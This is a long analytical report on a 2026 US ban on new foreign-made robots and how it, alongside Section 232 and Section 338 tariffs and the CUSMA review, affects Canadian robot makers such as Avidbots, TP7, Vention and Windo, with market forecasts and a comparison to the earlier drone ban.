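Windo's system combines a drone with pressurized pure water, software and training. Customers use it in Canada, the United States, Europe and Mexico in place of scaffolding and lifts. The robot ban excludes drones, so Windo's aircraft fall under the earlier drone ban instead. Under that ban, the FCC (2025) let retailers keep importing and selling models it had already approved.

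The effect on Windo depends on who makes its aircraft. If Windo uses an approved drone from another company, it can keep supplying American customers with that model. If it builds its own, or wants to switch to a newer foreign one, it needs an exemption under the drone procedure. It should also watch the FCC's proposal on "military-grade" drones, which might cover a window-cleaning drone because of its weight or sensors.

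### Moving production south

Moving production to the United States is a natural choice for a company that sells most of its robots there, and only this move can end its dependence on the Department of War.

If the company moves its assembly line but ships its usual parts to the new plant, the robot may still fail the parts test. In that case, the company would have paid for the move and would still need an exemption, although its application would look much stronger.

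An exemption does not require a company to close its Canadian factory, but a small workshop may become too expensive to keep open. Suppose a workshop in Ontario costs $700,000 a year to run, apart from parts, and builds 100 robots, of which 70 go to American customers. Each robot carries $7,000 of that cost. If the company moves production of the 70 American robots to Michigan and the Ontario workshop's running costs stay the same, each of the remaining 30 carries more than $23,000. The company could shrink the workshop, but a small one may already have only one test area and one production manager. The company would be tempted to build all 100 robots in Michigan and ship 30 back to Canada.

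Canadian parts makers would lose orders at the same time, because the company would need to buy American parts to pass the test. A ban that directly affects a few dozen firms could therefore do wider damage.

Clearpath is a more hopeful example. It has had an American owner since 2023, but the University of Waterloo's *Made by Waterloo* says it still employs people in the region and its former staff work across the region's start-ups. A company can put its factory in one country and keep its research in another, though this arrangement may not last, since engineers who design a robot often want to be near the people who build it.

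Companies with authorized models have time to decide whether to open an American plant. An industry source told Manufacturing Dive that foreign makers of warehouse robots could keep selling an old model while they opened one. If the plant did not look worthwhile, they would keep selling the old model, and American customers would not get the new one. TP7 does not have this option because it has no old model to sell.

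### Changing suppliers or seeking an exemption

A robot built in Canada counts as foreign wherever its parts come from, so switching suppliers helps a company only if it also moves assembly to the United States or applies for an exemption.

A company with a limited budget should probably start by replacing any radios and processors from companies on the Covered List, since these can disqualify the whole robot and may cost little to change. Motors and laser scanners from companies not on the list are less urgent, though they would still appear in an exemption application as a dependence on China.

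A start-up should decide where it will build its robot before it chooses new suppliers, because changing parts can mean redesigning the robot. A new motor may need new mounts, control software and safety tests. A start-up that replaces Chinese motors with Canadian ones, then moves to Michigan and needs American ones, has to do that work twice.

A company that wants to keep building in Canada can sell new mobile robots to American businesses only if it gets an exemption. Avidbots is better placed to apply than TP7 because its product has a sales record and it can pay for lawyers out of continuing American sales. TP7 needs an exemption more urgently but has less to support an application. It might do better to have an American partner with an existing factory build its robot under license. TP7 would give up part of its profit but would not need to raise money for a plant.

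### Selling outside the United States

A Canadian company can still sell new robots in Canada, Europe, Asia and Latin America. It can also sell to American companies for use in their plants outside the United States. The ban stops an American carmaker from importing a new Canadian robot into Ohio, but not from installing the same robot at its plant in Ontario or Mexico.

The drawback of selling outside the United States is that Chinese companies can sell there too. The ban protects established sellers from new Chinese models only in the American market, so a Canadian start-up has to compete with those models everywhere else. Chinese makers may also cut their prices to make up for lost American sales. Fox already says he cannot match Chinese prices for hardware.

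Distance also makes Europe harder to serve. A company in Kitchener can send a technician to Michigan by car when a robot breaks down, but in Germany it needs a local partner or its own staff. Europe is therefore a realistic market for a company that already sells there, such as Windo, but a slow replacement for the American market for a company that has just begun its first pilots in the US.

The US government also remains a possible customer, especially for makers of inspection robots or research platforms, though military sales take a long time.

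### How few robots Canada uses

Gariepy's preferred answer is for Canadian businesses to use more robots. Chatti and colleagues found that only 2.0 percent of enterprises in the industries they surveyed had adopted robotics by 2022. The survey counted robots with image recognition, automated guided vehicles and related AI systems, which are fairly close to the kinds of machine the ban covers.

Adoption was highest in manufacturing:

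| Type of enterprise | Share using robotics in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 8.4% |
| Retail | 3.3% |
| Agriculture | 2.8% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 2.2% |
| Wholesale | 1.8% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.9% |

The last figure is discouraging for makers of warehouse carriers. Large enterprises were also more likely to use robotics (9.1 percent) than small ones (1.6 percent).

International rankings also put Canada behind many of its peers. Chatti and colleagues cite a 2023 ranking in which Canada came 15th for industrial robots, behind Mexico and Thailand. The Peak reports that Canada came 13th in 2024 by the number of robots in operation, and that its new installations fell 12 percent that year. Because such totals partly reflect the size of a country's economy, the number of robots per worker is a fairer measure. Between 2016 and 2019, that number grew about half as much in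 Canadian manufacturing as in American manufacturing. The gap was even wider when the car industry was excluded.

The car industry's dominance helps explain why Canadian robot makers export. Those that do not serve carmakers have few customers at home and, as The Peak notes, must look abroad to grow. CBC News' *As AI moves into the physical world, is Canada missing the boat* (2026) reported the same weakness outside the car industry six months before the ban.

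Canadian demand would have to grow greatly to replace American sales. If a mobile-robot maker earned 75 percent of its revenue in the United States, as Vention does, and all its other customers were Canadian, their orders would have to quadruple to make up for losing the American market entirely. In the survey, another 0.6 percent of enterprises planned to adopt robotics within two years, which would raise the number of users by less than a third.

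Almost 95 percent of enterprises said robots were not relevant to their business. Some, such as small accounting firms, were surely right. Others may not have known what a modern robot can do, and the Canadian Robotics Council has blamed a lack of local success stories that owners could learn from.

In the survey, a quarter of the companies that had adopted robotics reported serious difficulty recruiting qualified staff. About a fifth cited a poor or slow return on the investment, and a similar share had trouble getting financial support. Only 7.7 percent named regulation as an obstacle. Training and financing would therefore probably do more than deregulation to help companies adopt robots, although companies that never bought one might have given different answers.

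Some evidence suggests that adopting robots would benefit Canadian firms. Chatti and colleagues cite research showing that those that adopted them became more productive and increased their workforce by nearly 20 percent on average. But growing firms are more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of that growth.

### Buying the best robots from anywhere

Gariepy sees an advantage for Canada in the ban. He told Smith that Canadian companies will be able "to access the best robots in the world, from everybody," while American companies cannot buy new foreign models. He wants Canada to compete with the United States in using robots as well as making them, and he thinks Canadian makers will improve by measuring themselves against the best.

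This is sound advice for companies that use robots. A Canadian food plant can choose among new American, Chinese, European and Canadian models, while a rival in New York State is limited to new American models, exempted foreign ones and older models. American makers are already selling to Canada. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company signed a commercial agreement with Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, according to Annex Business Media's *CRC says defence strategy contains significant implementation gap* (2026). In his June interview with Robotics and Automation News, Gariepy named manufacturing, resource extraction, agriculture, forestry and defence as the fields that robots could reshape within a decade, and Canada has large industries in most of them.

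The argument is weaker for companies that make robots. They need new customers to replace American ones, and an open Canadian market lets Chinese companies compete for the same orders. A mine that buys its first mobile robot from Shenzhen raises Canada's adoption rate but doesn't help Avidbots. The purchase might help Canadian integrators, who would install the robot and who outnumber robot makers by more than four to one. Gariepy's proposal could therefore benefit the industry as a whole but do little for the companies that the ban hurts most.

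The best robots may also not reach Canada. iPhone in Canada's *The US Just Banned New Chinese Robot Vacuums and Mowers* argues that Chinese vacuum makers may stop bringing new models to Canada because the Canadian market is about a tenth the size of the American one and may not justify a separate version. That could well happen with cheap household robots. It is less likely with industrial robots, which cost more and which suppliers usually set up for each customer anyway. Chinese companies will also keep developing new models for Europe and Asia, and adapting one for Canada should cost much less than designing one from scratch.

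### What Canadian governments have done

As of early December 2026, neither Ottawa nor any province appears to have announced a specific response to the robot ban. The industry was asking for more federal support well before July. More than 200 people met in Kingston, Ontario, in October 2025 to work toward a unified strategy for Canadian robotics (Dodds, 2025, *CRC 2025 Symposium brings together industry stakeholders to help shape the future*). In early 2026, the Canadian Robotics Council complained of a "significant implementation gap" in the federal government's new Defence Industrial Strategy.

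In EMSNow's *What is Canada's level of robotics readiness?*, Hallie Siegel, the Council's chief executive, gave Canada a C+ for its readiness to use robots and blamed a lack of support rather than talent. The Council represents companies that would benefit from public money, so the grade is not neutral, but the adoption figures support her.

To attract private money, the Council has also launched an investment committee whose founding members include partners from Inovia Capital, the Royal Bank of Canada and the venture arm of the federal development bank BDC. The committee wants more funding for robot makers and the industries that buy robots, and it plans to teach investors how to judge robotics start-ups. The ban makes start-ups harder to judge, because investors now have to estimate a company's chance of an exemption as well as the quality of its robots.

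Canada had no comparable robot ban when the American one began, and no government there seems to have proposed one since. Its existing restrictions on Chinese technology are narrower. In 2022, Ottawa banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from 5G networks. In May 2026, Ontario ordered its provincial police to stop using or buying Chinese-made drones (Callan, 2026, *Ontario government bans Chinese drones from police operations over data concerns*). These measures apply to sensitive networks and public buyers, and neither stops a private company from buying a Chinese robot.

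Ontario's order would be easy to adapt to robots. A province could ban Chinese robot dogs from its police forces and power plants and still let warehouses buy what they like. Such a rule would address the most serious spying risks and might steer some public purchases to Canadian makers.

A wider ban on Chinese robots would protect Canadian makers at home, and Ottawa could offer it to Washington in return for an exemption for Canadian robots. But it would end the open market that Gariepy sees as Canada's advantage, and if it covered parts, it would raise TP7's costs. The published guidance on exemptions does not promise applicants credit for their own government's restrictions, so Ottawa would be wise to get a commitment from the Department of War before giving up access to Chinese robots.

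## Tariffs on robots and on Canadian goods

If Ottawa won an exemption from the ban for Canadian robots, the United States could still put a tariff on them. At 25 percent, the importer of a $40,000 Canadian warehouse robot would owe $10,000 in tax when it crossed the border. The maker could cut its price to keep the customer, or the customer could decide the robot was worth the extra money. Under the ban, a new Ontario-built model without an exemption is illegal to sell in the United States at any price.

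The president sets tariffs under trade laws, but only the Department of War can exempt a robot from the ban. A trade deal that cut the tariff on Canadian robots to zero would not make any new model eligible for FCC authorization. A maker with a Conditional Approval would also still owe any duty on its robots.

In early December 2026, the United States had no tariff specifically on robots, though it had been considering one for more than a year. It already charged a 50 percent tariff on many other Canadian goods, including some robot parts.

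### The investigation of imported robots

The US could impose a tariff on robots under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which the Commerce Department investigates whether imports threaten national security. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that the department opened its investigation of robots, industrial machinery and their parts on September 2, 2025.

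The investigation covers much more than the FCC ban. According to 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, it includes:

- industrial robots
- computer-controlled machines that mill, turn or grind metal
- stamping machines and presses
- machines that cut, weld or handle workpieces, including laser and water-jet cutters
- industrial furnaces and autoclaves
- tool changers and the fixtures that hold a part in place.

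The ban does not cover most of this equipment because it stays in one place. The most important difference for Canada is that a tariff, unlike the ban, could apply to fixed robot arms and parts. This could make Mecademic's arms and Robotiq's grippers more expensive for American customers. Avidbots could pay a tariff on its authorized robots while the ban kept its new ones out. A tariff would affect TP7 least, because it cannot sell its robots in the United States.

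Trump announced his decision on October 28, 2026, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). He accepted Commerce's finding that these imports threaten national security but did not impose a tariff. According to Stan, the stated reasons were that the country needs the machines to build aircraft, ships and munitions, that American companies do not make enough of them, and that components from unnamed "foreign entities" carry cybersecurity risks.

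Trump told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose. They must update him within 180 days, by April 26, 2027, but no tariff starts automatically on that date. If the talks fail, or an agreement does not work, Trump may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a program to encourage investment in American production.

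Trump may well be in no hurry to impose tariffs on robots. *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒, reports that this was the third time in about three months that he chose talks over tariffs after a Section 232 investigation, following wind turbines and commercial aircraft. 凤凰网 notes that the delay also pushed any robot tariff past the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was a leading issue.

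People in the robot industry nonetheless took the decision as a signal of where policy was heading. Brendan Schulman of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics told reporters that it strongly suggested government support for a domestic supply chain. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis cautioned against reading it as a robot tariff but thought it made the direction of policy clear. A Canadian company deciding where to build its next factory already has to plan for the cost of a tariff that might arrive in 2027.

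### Who supplies American robots

The Commerce Department asked for public comments before reaching its finding, but the FCC did not ask for any before the ban. Two Washington research groups told the department that most of the foreign supply comes from American allies.

The United States imported $707 million worth of industrial robots in 2024 and exported $169 million worth, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Most of the imports came from Japan, Germany and South Korea, and only $29.7 million, about 4 percent, came from China. The foundation considered the growth in robot imports good for the United States overall, partly because Japanese and Korean firms had brought robots with them when they built American factories. It expected China's share to rise steeply.

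These figures are based on where robots were made, so they miss some Chinese ownership. *RFI Response*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that four companies hold 75 percent of the world market for industrial robots. One of them, KUKA, is a German company that now has a Chinese owner, but the robot arms it builds in Germany count as imports from Germany.

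CSET found that the US depends even more on allies for parts. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan has 80 percent of the market for the type of precision gear it makes, and German firms are strong in grippers. No country has a complete robot supply chain. The comment barely mentions Canada, naming one company, Sanctuary AI, as a developer of humanoids.

This evidence supports the finding that the United States relies on imports, but it is a poor argument for taxing all of them. A tariff on Japanese gears would immediately raise costs for American robot makers, while an American gear maker might take years to appear, if one appeared at all. CSET explains that robot makers' orders are rarely large enough to sustain a parts business, so most suppliers also sell to carmakers or aircraft makers. Probably no one would build a gear factory because of a small tariff on robot gears.

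Some robot companies are expanding in the United States even without a tariff. 商傳媒 reports that Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments there. Robert Little, a former robotics strategy chief at the components company Novanta, worried more about the domestic shortage of sensors, actuators and precision gears.

The size of that shortage is hard to check. CSET warned the department that estimating American demand for robots and components was nearly impossible because companies rarely publish how many they buy or what goes into them.

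### Vention's argument against a tariff

Vention, a Montreal factory-automation company that earns most of its revenue in the United States, was an early critic. Its founder, Etienne Lacroix, said that a robot tariff "might be a contradiction with the goal of reshoring manufacturing." He argued that automation would be one of the keys to bringing factories back while keeping prices where customers expect them. Bloomberg Law's *3M's Robotics Supplier Says New Tariffs Will Hurt US Factories* (2025) dates the interview to October 3, ten months before the FCC ban. Despite the headline, there were no new robot tariffs at that point, only the investigation.

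Vention sells complete workstations, each with a robot arm, a frame and a computer. Its customers include Apple, Tesla and GE Aerospace. The chocolate maker Hershey planned to have 15 of the workstations by the end of 2025, mainly to stack and move goods. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the simplest workstation costs about $50,000, and that the arms come from suppliers such as ABB, Fanuc and Universal Robots.

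If such a station saved a small Ohio factory $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in two years. A 25 percent tariff on the full price, if Vention passed it on, would raise the price to $62,500 and the payback period to two and a half years. Lacroix said small businesses already see too much uncertainty to "bet two years up front," so some would probably not buy.

Lacroix has an interest in avoiding a tariff, but his argument is sound for factories that use robots and don't make them. American manufacturers had about 465,000 unfilled jobs in July 2025, and a tariff on machines that could do some of that work would not help fill them. The effect might be smaller for complicated projects. Julie Shah, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the main cost of automation is making the robot useful, not buying it. A tariff on hardware would not apply to what companies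 pay American engineers to do that work.

A robot tariff would also help some companies. American makers of robot arms could charge more, and foreign makers would have another reason to open an American plant. Vention could assemble its stations in the United States, though it would still pay the tariff on any imported arms.

### The 50 percent duties on Canadian goods

The United States also charges extra duties on Canadian goods under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets the president charge up to 50 percent on goods from a country he finds to be discriminating against American commerce. No president had used it to impose tariffs until Trump signed three proclamations against Canada on July 20, 2026, one each concerning cars, alcohol and dairy. Tabor, O'Casey and colleagues (2026) report in *50 Percent Opening Bid* that the three proclamations covered nearly $20 billion of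 imports from Canada.

Only the car proclamation matters to robot companies, because its list also covers machinery and electronics. In the White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026), Trump objects to Canada's 25 percent surtax on American vehicles and blames it for a fall in Canadian imports of those vehicles from about $25.9 billion to $20.3 billion in a year. Canada has charged the surtax since April 2025, in response to American tariffs on cars, and does not apply it to any other country's vehicles.

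The duties began on August 22, according to US Customs and Border Protection's instructions to importers, *CSMS # 69606660*. The latest changes to the product list took effect on October 30, which is sometimes mistakenly given as the duties' starting date. Trump ordered those changes a week earlier in the White House's *Further Modifying the Scope of Products of Canada* (2026). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 22 products removed and 100 added.

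Robots do not appear to be on the list. The White House's *Annex II* (2026), which set out the July list by customs code, omits both codes for industrial robots, as well as motors, gears and batteries. The White House's *Annex I* (2026), which contains the September additions, includes no robots either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mentions instruments and valves among the October additions, but no robots.

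Large commercial robot vacuums may be an exception. The July list includes vacuum cleaners with a motor above 1,500 watts or a dust container above 20 liters, according to code descriptions compiled by the Huron Chamber of Commerce (2026) in Ontario. Household robot vacuums would normally be too small to fall under that code. A robot that scrubs floors with water may have a different code, so a maker such as Avidbots may want to check with a customs broker.

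The July list clearly covers several robot parts, including digital cameras, printed circuits, radio remote controls, some optical measuring instruments and a broad category of communication equipment that normally includes Wi-Fi modules.

| Canadian product | FCC ban | Section 232 robot tariff | Section 338 duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warehouse carrier | Blocked without an exemption | None yet | Apparently not listed |
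| Warehouse carrier authorized before July 28 | Allowed | None yet | Apparently not listed |
| Fixed welding arm | Not covered | None yet | Apparently not listed |
| Motors and gears | Not covered | None yet | Apparently not listed |
| Cameras and printed circuits | Not covered when sold separately | None yet | 50% |

A Canadian camera mounted in a finished robot normally enters the country as part of the robot, so the importer would not owe the duty on it. The same camera would cost 50 percent more if it were shipped alone to a robot factory in Michigan. The duties therefore work against the ban's aim of bringing robot assembly to the United States. A Canadian company that moves its assembly there but keeps buying parts in Canada could owe a duty it did not pay before.

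The duty can also make the new American robot count as foreign. The Michigan robot, for example, has $33,000 of American parts and $17,000 of foreign parts, so it passes the ban's parts test at 66 percent. If $4,000 of the foreign parts are Canadian cameras and printed circuits, the duty adds $2,000 to their cost. That lowers the American share of the same robot to 63.5 percent, below the required 65.

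Metal parts can carry even higher duties. Trump at first exempted goods that already faced Section 232 duties, but Cole International, a customs broker, says the two can apply together since September 15. The September list added aluminum profiles, the bars many companies use to build machine frames. Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026) confirms that the duties still applied together after the October changes. Some Canadian aluminum now faces a 100 percent duty. A company that ships loose profiles to American customers would probably pay that rate, while one that ships a complete machine might avoid it, because customs officers usually classify the machine as a whole.

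In response, Canada has charged tariffs of 15, 25 or 50 percent on hundreds of American products since September 8. These may raise costs for robot makers in Ontario or Quebec that buy American parts.

Robots are not on the American tariff list, but Trump could add them. He has changed the list twice since August, and the law lets him add products by proclamation, without an investigation. He can also ban imports under the same law, and since September 29 he has barred certain Canadian motorcycles, alcohol and dairy products.

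An American court could end the Section 338 duties. The Gellert Global Group brought the first challenge at the US Court of International Trade in October, according to Newsroom America. Tabor and colleagues say it is unclear whether a later trade law replaced Section 338 and whether a federal trade commission must investigate first. A victory for Gellert would make Canadian cameras cheaper in Michigan but would not affect the FCC ban.

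### What CUSMA offers Canada

The Section 338 duties apply in full to Canadian goods that meet the rules of origin of CUSMA, the North American trade agreement, even though its members promised not to raise tariffs on such goods. The earlier American tariffs on Canada, imposed under an emergency powers law, exempted them.

The agreement called for a joint review in July 2026, six years after it took effect. If all three countries had confirmed they wanted to continue, it would have run until 2042. Without that confirmation, it stays in force until 2036, with a review every year. According to Tabor and colleagues, the review was still under way on July 29, and the talks with Canada were behind those with Mexico. The three governments do not appear to have announced an extension by early December.

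Canada could ask a CUSMA panel to rule on the duties or the ban. Only a government can bring such a case, so a company like TP7 would depend on Ottawa. If Canada won and the United States kept the measure in place, Canada could suspend trade benefits of equal value, usually by raising its own tariffs. Canada has already raised tariffs without a ruling. A ruling in its favour would make that retaliation easier to defend, but it could not force the FCC to authorize a robot.

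The agreement also has a national security exception, Article 32.2, which allows a country to take any measure that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves most of the judgment to the country that invokes it. The older exception in the world trade rules covers only certain situations, such as war, arms dealing and nuclear materials, but CUSMA's has no such list.

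This makes the robot ban very difficult to challenge. The United States has formally found that foreign robots are a security risk, and a panel would probably be reluctant to second-guess that finding, even if the case against Canadian robots in particular is weak. A robot tariff under Section 232 would be similarly difficult to challenge because it would also rest on a security finding.

Canada's case against the Section 338 duties is stronger. Trump justified them by Canada's treatment of American cars and did not claim that Canadian cameras or cement posed a security risk. The United States could invoke the national security exception, but it would have to explain how a car surtax relates to national security. It could also argue that Canada broke the agreement first.

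Canada could also file a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the US argument that national security justified its earlier steel and aluminum tariffs. The United States appealed to a body that has too few members to hear cases, so the rulings never took effect. A Canadian complaint about robots could easily end the same way.

### Robots in the trade talks

A negotiated settlement would help Canadian companies more than a legal victory, but the talks have gone badly. Prime Minister Mark Carney told his negotiators to suspend them late on August 21, hours before the Section 338 duties began, according to BDO's *Importers Face New 50% Tariffs on Canadian Goods*. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump’s Response to Canada’s Continued Retaliation* (2026), issued on September 8, Greer accused Canada of having "walked away from a near-final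 trade deal" and of choosing "senseless retaliation."

Neither government appears to have said publicly that they discussed robots or the FCC ban, though officials may have done so in private. The known disputes concern cars, alcohol and dairy, industries that are far larger and more politically sensitive than a few dozen robot makers.

The October proclamation gives Ottawa a reason to raise the subject. Lutnick and Greer can choose Canada for the robot talks, and Canada could ask them to exempt its robots and parts from any tariff. Ottawa would still need a class exemption from the Department of War to free new models from the ban.

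## What the ban does to the American robot market

Ottawa could more easily win an exemption if American companies also wanted Canadian robots. Their demand will depend on how well the United States can supply itself once new foreign models stop arriving. Supporters of the ban expect it to create an American industry, while critics expect higher prices and fewer robots.

### The case for a protected market

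FCC chair Brendan Carr said on August 6 that "now is the time to onshore a lot of the investment," according to ChinaTechNews' *FCC chair says robot import restrictions aim to boost US production* (2026). He wanted to act before the country had thousands or millions of risky devices to deal with.

American humanoid makers start far behind their Chinese competitors. The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the Associated Press. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Chinese humanoids often cost half as much as American ones or less, according to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid robot ban aims at China’s robotics lead*. Selling only a few hundred robots makes it hard for a company to lower its price, which in turn limits its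 sales.

Alden argues that the ban could help an American company compete with Unitree. American researchers and start-ups mostly develop their software on Unitree's robots, because these are the only humanoids on sale with an open development platform. Every sale adds to Unitree's data, its spare-parts network and the community of developers who know its machines. Alden says no American company would rationally invest in a cheap, open competitor under those conditions, but investors might fund an "American Unitree" if Unitree could not sell its future models commercially.

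It is less clear who would buy robots from an American equivalent of Unitree. Alden says most American demand for foreign humanoids comes from researchers, who can still import new models for testing, so he expects little change in demand for Unitree's next generation. If he is right, the ban also creates little demand for an American replacement, at least until ordinary businesses start buying humanoids. The FCC has proposed lowering the limit on test imports, which Alden supports. That would create more demand for an American replacement, but at researchers' expense.

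The ban should help American makers faster where they already have a good product. Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, is the benchmark for inspecting utilities and oil and gas sites, but cheaper Chinese robot dogs have become common at those sites, according to ABI Research's *From Drones to Robots*. As those models age, Boston Dynamics should win some of the customers who use them.

The ban is also supposed to bring the production of parts to the United States. The market research firm IDC doubts that it will. Its *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) says that "made in America" usually means assembled there from foreign parts, and predicts that companies moving production closer to home will mostly move final assembly. Assembly alone is not enough to pass the ban's 65 percent parts test. Alden wants the Department of War to exempt American makers while they develop domestic suppliers. An exemption would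 keep their robots on sale but give them less reason to develop those suppliers quickly.

Some executives who support the ban do not think it is enough. Kabir (2026), in *GrayMatter Robotics CEO*, wrote that the FCC was right but that protection alone would not win the robotics race. Brad Porter, who runs the American robot company Cobot, called the ban a "sensible first step" but said that protection is not the same as leadership (Koetsier, 2026, *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban*).

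### The cost to American companies

ZeroKey's chief executive, Matthew Lowe, told Smith that if the aim is to bring factories back to the United States, "you're kind of undermining your own goals" by denying them the best tools.

Intel told the FCC that its automated guided vehicles were essential to making chips in the United States and that no domestic alternative existed, according to *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026). Without the FCC's waiver, a rule meant to strengthen American industry could have disrupted Intel. A small manufacturer with the same problem may not know it can ask for a waiver, or may not have the lawyers to do so.

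Semafor expects the ban to make robots more expensive to build and sell in the United States, because Chinese hardware is cheaper. The robot investor Andrew Kang doubted that "something so extensive is the best option."

The highest estimate comes from OpenMind, whose research suggests that prices could triple, taking a $50,000 robot to $150,000. That seems too high as a general forecast because buyers can still get authorized models. If Chinese humanoids cost half as much as American ones, a buyer forced to switch would pay about twice as much. A robot built entirely without Chinese parts might cost three times as much, but the ban does not require that.

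The ban could slow adoption by reducing Americans' access and exposure to Chinese robots, as well as by raising prices. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), expects American start-ups and researchers to lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. In the same article, Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis says cheap Chinese humanoids have helped introduce Americans to the technology through promotions and entertainment. With fewer of them around, American makers would have to do more to introduce the public to humanoids themselves.

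Both sides may overestimate the ban's effect. ABI Research says most robotics projects fail after companies have bought the robots, during installation, testing and expansion. A factory without an engineer who can connect a robot to its other machines will struggle whether it buys a cheap Chinese robot or an expensive American one. ABI also expects defense spending to help the industry more than import bans will, because military budgets are steadier than commercial demand.

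### The 58 percent forecast

In October, Ganglani reported that IDC expected US humanoid revenue in 2030 to be 58 percent lower than it had forecast before the ban. If the earlier forecast had been $1 billion, for example, the new one would be $420 million, which could still be far more than Americans spend on humanoids in 2026.

The 58 percent figure first appeared in August, in IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), where it seems to be the loss in units, and the loss in revenue is nearly 80 percent. IDC may have revised its model by October, but since the figure is identical, a mix-up between units and revenue seems more likely.

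IDC estimates that the market will lose more than $6 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and that annual growth will slow from about 13 percent to 9 percent. Both estimates cover all the robots IDC tracks in depth, including household cleaners and commercial machines, though some coverage applies them to humanoids alone.

The August forecast gives these gaps from the baseline:

| Type of robot | 2027 | 2030 |
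|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

The middle row matters most to Canada, because companies such as Avidbots sell commercial robots.

IDC expects household robots to do best because their makers have many authorized models and American buyers are less eager for the newest features than European or Chinese buyers. Humanoids change quickly, so the authorization for an old model soon loses its value. IDC does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, and it says they still depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earths.

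IDC's August forecast implies that the average humanoid sold in the United States in 2030 would cost about half as much as in the baseline, since units fall by 58 percent and revenue by nearly 80 percent. Perhaps IDC expects Americans to keep buying cheap, older Chinese models and to miss out on expensive new ones. The forecast is still hard to reconcile with OpenMind's tripling of prices, so critics of the ban who cite both risk contradicting themselves.

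IDC calls this forecast its worst case and assumes the ban lasts until 2030. The forecast would be too pessimistic if the Department of War exempted many foreign robots, or if factories in the United States reached mass production sooner. Washington could also relax the ban as part of a deal with Beijing. Semafor suggested that the case-by-case approvals could give Washington a bargaining chip.

But the losses could also exceed IDC's worst case. IDC assumes that foreign makers can update the hardware of their authorized models without new authorizations, which generally requires a waiver under FCC rules. The FCC could also stop sales of older models, and China could withhold parts. Stieler says China makes more than 90 percent of rare-earth permanent magnets, which go into many robot motors.

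The baseline is uncertain too. CSET calls estimates of robot demand "inherently speculative", especially for humanoids, because no one knows when businesses will adopt them at scale. The forecast is more useful for showing which kinds of robots are most exposed than for its exact percentages.

IDC expects the ban to lead Chinese makers to redirect many of their commercial robots and humanoids to Europe, particularly Britain, France, Germany and Eastern Europe. Europe already buys more than twice as many of the robots IDC tracks as the United States does. IDC barely changes its forecast for China.

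Chinese makers may find Europe harder to sell in than IDC's model suggests. According to ABI, many have spent years trying to sell warehouse robots and other automation there without winning a large, lasting share of the market. European customers expect local engineers, spare parts and long-term software support, and low prices do not make up for a lack of these.

### What happened to drones

The ban on foreign drones took effect seven months before the robot ban, so it offers an early test of how such a ban affects a market. Before the drone ban, the Chinese companies DJI and Autel held about 90 percent and 3.8 percent of the American drone market, while the American maker Skydio held 3.1 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026).

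Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States then fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data cited in Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The ban is probably the main cause. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese drone shipments nose-dive on domestic restrictions, US ban* attributes the fall partly to tighter rules inside China, such as a requirement for tracking features, but those rules would mostly reduce sales within China. American importers may also have stocked up before the ban and ordered less afterward.

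The fall came even though authorized Chinese drones did not immediately disappear from the American market, as chinatechbite's *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* points out. But DJI said in an April court filing that the FCC had blocked 25 launches planned for 2026 and revoked authorizations for 14 existing products. A company can therefore lose sales well before its old models are obsolete.

American production would have had to grow a lot to replace the lost Chinese sales. As a rough guide, if Chinese companies held 94 percent of the market and their sales fell by 65 percent, Skydio would have needed to add about 20 times its own sales to fill the gap. The customs data do not include the prices American buyers paid, but a shortage of that size would normally raise them.

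Skydio had already left the consumer market in 2023. Stieler said in July that the United States still had no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, despite years of restrictions on Chinese ones. ABI cites Skydio as a success because government purchasing and support helped it grow. Skydio shows that government purchases can sustain an American manufacturer without giving hobbyists an affordable American drone. Seven months was too short to judge whether the new ban would lead to more factories.

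Robots differ from drones in several ways that matter here:

- American humanoid buyers have less to lose for now. Humanoids in the United States are still almost entirely for research and entertainment, while DJI drones were already everyday tools for farmers and photographers.
- Some American robot makers are already strong, including Boston Dynamics in robot dogs. They do not have to build a business from nothing.
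- The drone ban covers critical components, while American robot makers can still import Chinese motors and batteries.

The first two differences suggest that the robot ban will cause less immediate disruption than the drone ban did. The third makes it easier for American factories to start production, but reduces the pressure on them to make every part in the United States.

China has also shown that it can respond with export controls. On August 5, it began strict case-by-case reviews of exports of certain drones, parts and related technology to the United States. Similar controls on robot motors or magnets would hurt American robot makers while they were still looking for other suppliers.

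### Early effects on companies

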